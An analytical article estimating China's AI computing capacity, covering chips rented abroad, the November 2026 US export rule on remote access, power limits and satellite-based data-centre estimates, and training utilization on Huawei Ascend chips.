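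The upper bound of nine million is the amount available to rent, and China could be using all of it only if the world's commercial clouds had almost no other customers. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower bound. ChinaTalk's April estimate of about a million used the same sort of evidence, with a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

By November, ChinaTalk was using a new model and estimated the rented capacity suitable for frontier training at about 1.2 million H100e. It also reports that data centres in Johor and nearby Batam with probable Chinese tenants added 700,000 H100e between January and October. If China was already renting a million H100e in April, an increase of only 200,000 looks too small, unless the April figure included sites that were still filling up. That figure included a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, which ChinaTalk called its biggest variable.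 A lease can become public long before the chips are running, so an analyst who counts contracts may overstate current capacity.

Analysts have also disagreed about whether China can train large models on rented foreign chips. In April, ChinaTalk thought the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres would probably rule this out. In its November model, rented clusters instead make up a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced AI systems. The later view is more convincing because chips in training mostly exchange data with one another, so the developers can be far away. 80,000 Hours describes a Chinese team that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025, planning to train a model there and bring it back to China.

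### Totals for China

ChinaTalk's demand-side check also came to about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk gives the supply figure as 2.7 million, but the four supply channels add up to 2.84 million. The demand-side analyst had seen the supply figure before publishing, but ChinaTalk says the two analysts compared numbers only after finishing their calculations.

Even so, the second number depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of China's whole fleet is in operation at any moment. The calculation starts with estimates that China's AI services need 237,000 H100e running continuously and that 55 percent of the chips deployed for inference are busy at any moment, which together imply 431,000 H100e of inference hardware. A further 128,000 for training brings the total to just under 560,000. The calculation then divides this total by 20 percent to include chips that are in transit, in reserve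 or idle between training runs. Dividing by 30 percent would have given 1.9 million, and dividing by 10 percent would have given 5.6 million.

The last division also appears to count some idle chips twice. If 20 percent of the fleet is operating at any moment, the size of the fleet is the computing power in operation divided by 20 percent. Inference uses 237,000 H100e and training uses about 34,000, averaged over the year. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure, so the two counts no longer match.

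IFP published a higher estimate in October 2026. ServerNews reports that it put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, and 8.8 million in 2027, including about 2.8 million rented abroad. ChinaTalk's November model implies a somewhat higher total for 2026, between 5.5 and 6 million, because it puts rented computing power at roughly 1.12 million H200s, a fifth of China's supply.

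An increase from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100e in a year is plausible. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's 2026 output, 880,000 H100e, would cover about half of the increase, and smuggling, graphics cards and other Chinese chip designers could supply the rest. According to Hindustan Times, IFP attributes a fifth of China's supply, or about 900,000 H100e, to smuggling. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 if smuggling continued at a somewhat slower pace.

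China's official total for September 2026 is 2.6 million H100 equivalents if it counts 16-bit operations. IFP's figure is 3.6 million excluding rentals and 2.7 million excluding smuggled chips as well. The official total's closeness to the lower figure suggests that the ministry leaves out smuggled hardware, but the scope of its total is too unclear to confirm this.

IFP expects American designs to make up about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027. It expects China to add 4.2 million H100e that year, including 1.8 million through rentals, but it made this forecast before the United States restricted rentals. If rented capacity stayed at 1 million H100e, China's 2027 total would be 7 million instead of 8.8 million. If China lost all its rented capacity and did not replace it, the total would be 6 million.

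### The November 2026 rental rule

Before November 2026, Chinese companies generally treated renting computing power abroad as legal. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't specify whether that included chips whose computing power the entity rented. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the rule covered those chips, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) presents as somewhat surprising.

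BIS released the new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 220 B300s rated at their 4-bit speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group and covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must also assume the chips will be put to a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers.

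The rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports.

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule's wording covers nearly all visible rented capacity that China can use for frontier training, but how much China loses will depend on enforcement. BIS will decide applications case by case and has published no criteria. Chips used only for commercial recommendation systems are exempt, and this exemption could be large if ByteDance is the main tenant in Johor. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there isn't an export, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percent of rented capacity that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute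 by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

Suppliers have already reacted. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia has also reportedly asked manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. BIS had returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in the region, without approving or rejecting them.

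The effects on Chinese laboratories are harder to measure. Tencent's president said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule, and that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

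These are mostly predictions. Reuters reported the GLM-5.5 delay only a week after the rule took effect, and existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. American companies were also cracking down on distillation at the time, which could slow the same laboratories. Larger companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so any damage should appear first at smaller developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot.

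If Chinese tenants have to leave, other customers can rent the same chips, and some of those customers will probably be American. China's computing capacity could then fall and America's could rise.

### Retired chips

A count of everything China has ever bought will overstate its stock, because some of the hardware no longer works. A proper stock gives each year's purchases a survival rate:

$$S_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}A_{t-k}\,s_k$$

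Here A is the computing power acquired in a given year, and s is the share of it still in service k years later. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract burnt-out chips, which amounts to setting every s to 1.

The error is probably small. The oldest foreign chips in ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, A800s and a few from AMD, come to about 101,000 H100e. Removing them would lower its total of 2.84 million by less than 4 percent. Also removing the H800s, which Chinese companies bought in 2022 and 2023, would bring the reduction to less than 8 percent. Either change is well within the uncertainty about smuggling alone.

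A chip's age matters more in an estimate of frontier training capacity, because developers usually stop using chips for frontier training after about four years. By that standard, the A100s are already too old and the H800s soon will be, although both can still run finished models.

Smuggled chips may go out of use faster than legal ones because Nvidia won't service them. If a tenth of the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count had failed beyond repair, China would have lost about 45,000 H100e. When chips are rented, the data centre's owner is responsible for failures, but the tenant loses the capacity when the contract ends. The Carnegie Endowment reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved computing power for five to seven years, so without the new rule most of that capacity would have stayed in China's total until the early 2030s.

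## Electricity as a limit and as a measuring tool

A chip without electricity adds nothing to a country's training capacity, so the formula caps domestic computing power at E. An analyst who can measure a data centre's power from outside can also use that measurement to estimate how many chips it holds.

### Converting between power and chips

A data centre's IT power is the most electricity that its computing equipment can draw at once. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but the chip's share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking brings the total to 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for IT equipment outside the AI servers, which makes about 1,450. In general,

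$$N=\frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p\cdot s\cdot o}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{facility}}=P_{\text{IT}}\times \text{PUE}$$

Here N is the number of chips and p is the rated power of one chip. The server overhead, s, is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, and the IT overhead, o, is total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI usually sets s times o at 1.74, the value for an Nvidia GB200 rack.

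Facility power includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply as well as IT power. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A cloud company's 120-megawatt (MW) facility would therefore have 100 MW of IT power, enough for 69,000 H100s. It could instead run 48,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks, with the combined computing power of 121,000 H100s.

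Estimating computing capacity from electricity agrees well with other evidence for at least one large user. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Chinese companies disclose less, so analysts have to start from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap electricity. Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment must be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI counts the cooling towers, measures their fans, and estimates the towers' capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven towers, the model gave 210.5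 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Satellite images also show when a building starts operating. Spinning fans leave coloured smears because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and water vapour sometimes condenses above the cooling towers. These signs indicate that Huawei had one building running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. IT power rose from 42 MW to 87 MW and then to 170 MW.

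Epoch AI inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the estimate at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100e. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI calls the world's largest AI data centre.

Dividing 170 MW by 81,000 gives 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100e. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power, using an assumed draw per chip, so this ratio does not measure the chips' efficiency. The Horinger estimate implies 1.5 kW per 910C. A separate figure supports that assumption, since Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws 559 kW for 384 of the 910Cs, or 1.46 kW each, according to Tom's Hardware.

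| System | IT power per accelerator (kW) | H100e per accelerator | IT power per H100e (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 2.09 | 2.53 | 0.83 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| Huawei 910C and 910B, Horinger | 1.5 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Huawei 950DT, projected for Horinger | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power per H100e as a GB200 rack. With GB200 racks, the same 170 MW would run about 206,000 H100e. Even the older H100 needs nearly a third less power than Huawei's chips for the same computing capacity.

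Much of the difference comes from the older process used to make Huawei's dies. Huawei also needs more than three 910Cs to match one Blackwell chip, and each needs its own share of a server and network.

The comparison also depends on the number format. The 2.1 kW figure counts the 910C's 8-bit integer operations. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit floating point, so a developer who wanted to train in that format would have to use the chip's 16-bit arithmetic instead, which runs at half the speed, and the figure would be about 4 kW. This is why Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, appears much less efficient than its older ones in the last row of the table. The 950DT supports 8-bit floating point and would use slightly less power than the 910C for training in that format.

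### Where the estimates break down

A building can have all its cooling towers and still be partly empty. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's racks are 76 percent full, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with 62 data-centre projects. Huawei's own halls would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full.

Epoch AI expects its cooling model's estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Horinger means a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an implausible 1.5 GW for one building because the equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

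Satellite images don't show which chips a data center holds. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 221 MW of IT power and, assuming it holds 910Cs, 123,000 H100e. If it held H200s instead, the same power would run about 152,000. The estimate also implies 1.8 kW per H100e, 15 percent less than at Horinger, although the main chip is supposed to be the same.

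Companies' own power figures are often ambiguous. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW was facility power instead of IT power, its computing total would fall to just over a million H100e, though Epoch AI considers this unlikely. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI found enough cooling for only about 350 MW, too little to run the site's reported 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power.

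Power capacity is also a poor measure of how busy the chips are. A spinning fan shows that a building is operating, but the chips inside could still be idle much of the time. Tencent estimated that average use of AI processors in Chinese computing centres was below 30 percent, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

The same article provides a rough check on the Horinger estimate. According to official documents, the New Area has 146 exaflops of "intelligent computing". If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals 148,000 H100e, and Huawei's campus would account for a little over half. If it counts 8-bit operations, the whole area has only 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, and it fits the evidence that China's national total also uses a 16-bit format.

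### China has more power than chips

The 880,000 H100e that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would draw 1.85 GW at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e. That is probably too low, because most of those accelerators are 950s, which use more power per H100e. Counting 1.5 kW for each 910C and 1.8 kW for each 950 gives about 2.5 GW, or 3.6 GW with cooling.

Either figure is small compared with the growth of China's power supply. The United States adds tens of gigawatts of generating capacity in a typical year, and China added more than eight times as much in 2025 as the United States did (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, 2026). Much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, whose average output is well below their capacity. But Inner Mongolia alone had 117 GW of wind turbines in June, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026),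 which cites the Financial Times. Turbines in the region typically average 35 to 40 percent of their capacity, which would give more than 40 GW. The region also has about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants.

There is also no sign that electricity limits China's total stock of AI chips. IFP's October estimate puts 3.6 million H100e inside the country. At Horinger's efficiency, they would need about 7.6 GW of IT power, or 11 GW with cooling. China has about 24 GW of working data centres, with another 50 GW announced or under construction. Ordinary servers use part of the 24 GW, so less than that is available for AI chips.

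DeepSeek's plans show the imbalance at a single site. According to TechNode (2026), the company wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. Those chips would use half of Huawei's expected 950DT production for 2026 but need only about 0.3 GW. Tom's Hardware, in an article on another Chinese site, says China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

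Cheap power also makes inefficient chips affordable to run. Data centres in Horinger pay about 0.36 yuan, or 5 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. Electricity to run and cool one H100e there all year would cost roughly $1,300. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's largest case cost $17,700 per H100e, so electricity costs give a Chinese developer little reason to turn down more chips.

Chinese builders are fast as well. Data centres near Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. The turbine maker Envision finished the first 120 MW of a campus there in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Envision is pairing the first 240 MW with 420 MW of its own wind turbines, which should supply a little over 60 percent of the electricity. Batteries can cover some calm hours,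 but the campus will still need power from elsewhere.

### The United States has more chips than China and less spare power

The American problem is larger because American companies have many more chips to power. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, or 23 million H100e. If each draws about as much power as the accelerators in Nvidia's current GB300 racks, they will need 13 GW of IT power. Using the GB200's power per H100e instead gives 19 GW. Cooling raises the total to roughly 17 to 25 GW for one year of one company's chips, most of which will go to the United States.

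In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data-centre capacity to grow from 120 GW to 240 GW by the end of the decade, with AI accounting for three-quarters of the increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That averages about 22 GW a year for AI, roughly the power needed to run Nvidia's 2026 chip production alone. This leaves little room for growth in Nvidia's sales, or for Google's and Amazon's chips, unless companies retire older hardware to free up power.

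Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data centre capacity in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeds the peak demand their grids can currently support, and that the IEA does not expect all of it to be built. New transmission lines can take several times as long to build as the data centres they serve. The Carnegie Endowment says permitting rules and political opposition also increasingly constrain the American lead.

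Tom's Hardware summed up the outlook by calling grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck, but the IEA's own account also lists shortages of memory chips and advanced packaging. In April, the IEA expected the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Shortages of power equipment could last longer. *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

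Many American developers are trying to avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. In August 2026 they planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *AI převrátila boj se změnou klimatu naruby*. Most of these plants are far from producing power. In its April report, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres worldwide by 2030, and found that about a fifth of American projects had begun clearing land or building. A site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load.

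Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short of about 49 GW by 2028, almost as much as the 56 GW they have now. Such forecasts depend on how many planned data centres will be built. A Brookings analysis described in IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* assumes that only 183 GW of a 509 GW pipeline will be complete by 2032. If developers abandon most of their plans for reasons other than a lack of power, much of the projected shortage will disappear.

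In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Patel argues that scaling power in the United States will not be a problem and that ASML's lithography machines will be the main constraint by 2030. The costs support Patel's view on power. Power infrastructure accounts for $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion that Brookings estimates for a 200 MW AI campus, so even tripling that cost would raise the total by only about 10 percent. A developer can afford to pay far more for power than most other customers, but paying more cannot immediately shorten a five-year queue for turbines.

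On this evidence, electricity already delays American projects, but so do shortages of memory and packaging. Electricity is more likely to become the main limit after 2027, if memory production catches up with demand before the grid does.

### Whether electricity will decide the contest

Heffernan, a financial commentator, argues that energy will decide the AI contest between the United States and China. On this view, China can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together and supplying more electricity, while American companies run short of power. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects this for the next few years, arguing that the need for energy is "downstream of the need for AI chips". It predicts that the United States will find enough power through 2027 and 2028.

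If the United States and China had unlimited supplies of their current chips and filled all their existing data centres with them, the United States would have 56 GW of capacity and China 24 GW. China would need 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, so it would have only about 17 percent of the American computing total. It would need 140 GW to draw level. Even if China added all 50 GW of its planned capacity and the United States built nothing, China would reach only 53 percent.

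The efficiency gap may also widen. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that Google's site will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, cutting power use from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW per H100e. Most of the added capacity would come from newer chips, not extra power. The site in Ulanqab with possible links to ByteDance is due to more than triple in size by late 2027 but stay at 1.8 kW per H100e.

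For Heffernan to be right, American companies would have to leave large numbers of chips unused for lack of power, and China would have to get enough chips to use its surplus electricity. The first could happen by 2028 if Morgan Stanley's forecast is correct. The second looks unlikely before 2030 without foreign chips or memory. In 2028, Huawei is expected to produce nearly 1 million H100e using Chinese memory, while Nvidia is expected to produce nearly 100 million. If half of Nvidia's chips that year had no electricity, the other half would still have about 50 times as much computing power as Huawei's.

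The optimistic forecast for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e. At Horinger's efficiency, running a year's production would take 25 to 38 GW of IT power, and China's ability to supply it would become a real advantage. The AI Futures Project expects significant numbers of Chinese-made chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States tightens its controls, and accepts that slower AI progress would favour China. American companies could respond to a power shortage at home by building abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are already using their energy to attract developers.

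A change in export policy could bring the date forward. A million H200s would need about 1.5 GW of IT power, which China could supply far more easily than it could make equivalent chips. An American power shortage would also weaken the objection that selling these chips to China leaves fewer for American customers, because those customers might not have the power to run them.

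## From installed chips to usable training compute

Two countries with the same number of accelerators, all installed and powered, can get very different amounts of training out of them. The arithmetic in a training run is the product of four numbers:

$$F=N\cdot r\cdot u\cdot T$$

F is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, r is each chip's rated operations per second, u is utilization, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e for 100 days, trains with 8-bit numbers and reaches 30 percent utilization:

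$$100{,}000\times 1.979\times 10^{15}\times 0.30\times 8.64\times 10^{6}\approx 5.1\times 10^{26}$$

With 16-bit numbers and the same utilization, the total would be half that.

A common approximation converts F into the size of a model:

$$F\approx 6\,P\,D$$

D is the number of tokens in the training text and P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token, so P is much smaller than the total number of parameters. The run above could train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 85 trillion tokens.

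That is very large compared with the training runs of Chinese models for which estimates exist. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that training took 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and about 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The K3 figure assumes that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan. The example is 51 times as large as the LongCat run, 21 times as large as K3's, and five times the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under a 2023 American executive order. Comparing it with the latest American models is harder because little public data exists on closed models released since early 2025. F also leaves out algorithmic efficiency, which affects how capable a model the same number of operations can produce.

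### What lowers utilization

Developers measure utilization by dividing the operations that the model's training requires, usually 6PD, by the most the chips could have done in the same time. The required operations exclude repeated work, such as recalculating intermediate results, which developers often discard to save memory.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21 percent for a model pretrained on Nvidia B300s when the run was going smoothly, and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Both are shares of the B300's 16-bit rating of 2,250 trillion operations a second. As a share of the 8-bit rating, 18 percent becomes 9 percent, and the example run would shrink to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An analyst who multiplies a 16-bit utilization figure by an 8-bit rating will get twice the correct answer.

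*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes in detail what takes up time when training on Huawei's chips. The team post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, the first stage. With open-source settings, the team reached only 11.67 percent utilization.

Communication between chips took 52 percent of the processors' time, partly because memory was short. Software treats the two halves of a 910C as separate processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so the team had to split each layer of the model among several of them. When p processors share a layer, each does 1/p of the arithmetic but, in the usual scheme, exchanges data equal to 2(p − 1)/p times the layer's output. Going from four processors per layer to two, as the team did for part of the model, cuts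 the data exchanged per arithmetic operation by two-thirds.

Memory bandwidth was another cause. V4 uses sparse attention, which selects which earlier parts of a text to consult. The steps in this method took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication. In the slowest of them, the arithmetic units were busy less than 10 percent of the time because they were waiting for data. In ordinary matrix multiplication, the matrix units were busy more than 90 percent of the time.

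The team rearranged the work, rewrote the slowest routines with the help of an AI agent, and merged many small operations so that the chips moved data to and from memory less often. These software changes raised utilization to 34.22 percent, nearly tripling the output of the same chips. A count of installed hardware would not show this improvement.

Huawei's software, CANN, has had far less of this kind of work than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Even for inference, which is easier, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of a popular serving program only partly matched the CUDA version's features, and how closely it matched varied from release to release. Chinese laboratories are now helping to fix this. DeepSeek and Huawei have adapted the programming tool TileLang to Ascend and worked on it using a system of 128 Ascend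 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026).

Failures reduce usable compute further. One broken chip can halt a whole run, because the others need its results, and the developer then restarts from the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 44,000 B300s, rated at 100,000 H100e, would lose a chip about once an hour. A cluster of Ascend 950DTs with the same rating would need 196,000 chips and lose one every 13 minutes. Good engineering can limit the lost time. Meituan reported in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators was available 98.48 percent of the time, although an available cluster can still have low utilization.

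### Linking more chips together

Chip designers reduce the communication problem by building systems in which a group of chips shares a very fast network. Huawei's CloudMatrix is one such system, and the company plans to ship a much larger one, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026.

| System | Chips | Combined rating (H100e) | Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | Full speed between any two chips? |
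|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 310 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,200 | 1.0 | No |

On paper, a CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia rack in 16-bit arithmetic, but it uses more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. If both systems train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the Nvidia rack has slightly more computing power.

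The larger group still helps because data leaving an Nvidia rack moves at about a ninth of the speed it does inside, and keeping more chips in one fast network avoids some of those slow transfers. This arrangement particularly suits mixture-of-experts models, since a developer can spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the right ones. *SLAI T-Rex* supports this with measurements on a CloudMatrix, where traffic between experts made up only 14.5 percent of communication time. Most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing work from one group of chips to the next.

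With 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Each chip can send data into this network at the 1.0 terabyte a second shown in the table, but data for a distant chip may have to pass through congested links. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows real work.

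Linking chips also doesn't increase their number. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs, each with about the rated computing power of 23 Nvidia racks. Adding weaker chips increases communication and failures, which waste some of the added computing power.

### Training on Chinese chips

Huawei has shown that its own engineers can train a large model on Ascend chips. Its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0 percent utilization for a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9 percent on 4,000 before the team improved communication, memory use and the balance of work among experts. The system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, processing the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0 would take more than nine months, so the test is stronger evidence of efficiency than of scale.

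DeepSeek, an outside customer, had a much worse experience the same year. Chinese authorities reportedly persuaded it to train its R2 model on Ascends, but it ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limitations of CANN. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascends for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* points out that the story rests on a Financial Times report, that DeepSeek has never confirmed it, and that nobody has identified which Ascend system DeepSeek used. The episode is good evidence about CANN in 2025 but weaker evidence about Huawei's hardware, because DeepSeek may have had only a few months to move its programs from CUDA.

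DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in April 2026. The evidence for inference on Huawei chips is strong, since Huawei adapted its whole line of Ascend systems to run the model. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei claimed only that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training. V4-Flash is the smaller version, using 13 billion parameters per token compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. Huawei did not specify which stage of training, and Quartz (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware was unknown.

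A Huawei-led team, not DeepSeek, reportedly post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government described a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence of large-scale pretraining on domestic chips. Meituan states in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that it trained and deployed the model entirely on specialised AI chips. TechRadar reports in *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* that Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and no Nvidia hardware. Pretraining took more than a month, according to Tabbit's summary of Meituan's account, *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier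 saved version and retrain from there.

These disclosures are enough to estimate the chips' useful speed. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread over 50,000 chips and 30 days, that is about 78 trillion useful operations per chip per second. The true rate was probably lower, because Meituan gave the number of chips and the length of the run as minimums.

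Converting that rate to utilization requires knowing the chip, which Meituan hasn't named. Cunningham argues that it was the Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan mentioned having less memory per accelerator than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes. But each half of a 910C has 64, and XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others take this as a sign that Meituan used 910Cs. Utilization would be about 20 percent if the 50,000 chips were 910Bs or halves of 910Cs, and about 10 percent if they were whole 910Cs.

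| Run | Stage | Chip | Utilization (16-bit) | Useful operations per chip (trillion a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pretraining | Nvidia B300 | 18% | 405 |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Post-training | Ascend 910C | 34% | 270 |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Pretraining | Ascend, probably 910B | 30% | 120 |
| *LongCat-2.0* | Pretraining | Undisclosed Chinese chip | 10–20% | about 78 |

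The last column is calculated from each chip's 16-bit rating, except in LongCat's row. The Beam and LongCat figures allow for at least some lost time, while the two Huawei results appear to describe training that was running normally. Even so, the table does not support the idea that Ascends always reach lower utilization than Nvidia's chips. A slower processor is easier to keep supplied with data, so its utilization can be higher while it does less work.

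According to Li (2026), *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, DeepSeek plans a more demanding test, with the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for its next model. If DeepSeek pretrains V5 on Ascends and the model is competitive, that would overturn the lesson many people drew from R2. But Huawei has yet to deliver many of the chips.

### The leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder

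In July 2026, a transcript of an investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread online. Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended a fundraising round a few days later and described the remarks as "widely attributed" to Liang. The suspension makes the transcript more credible, but it doesn't confirm any particular number in it.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where the modeled output of one Nvidia GB300 is about three times that of an Ascend 950DT. Cunningham also concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, which consists largely of generating and scoring answers, but this does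 not show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

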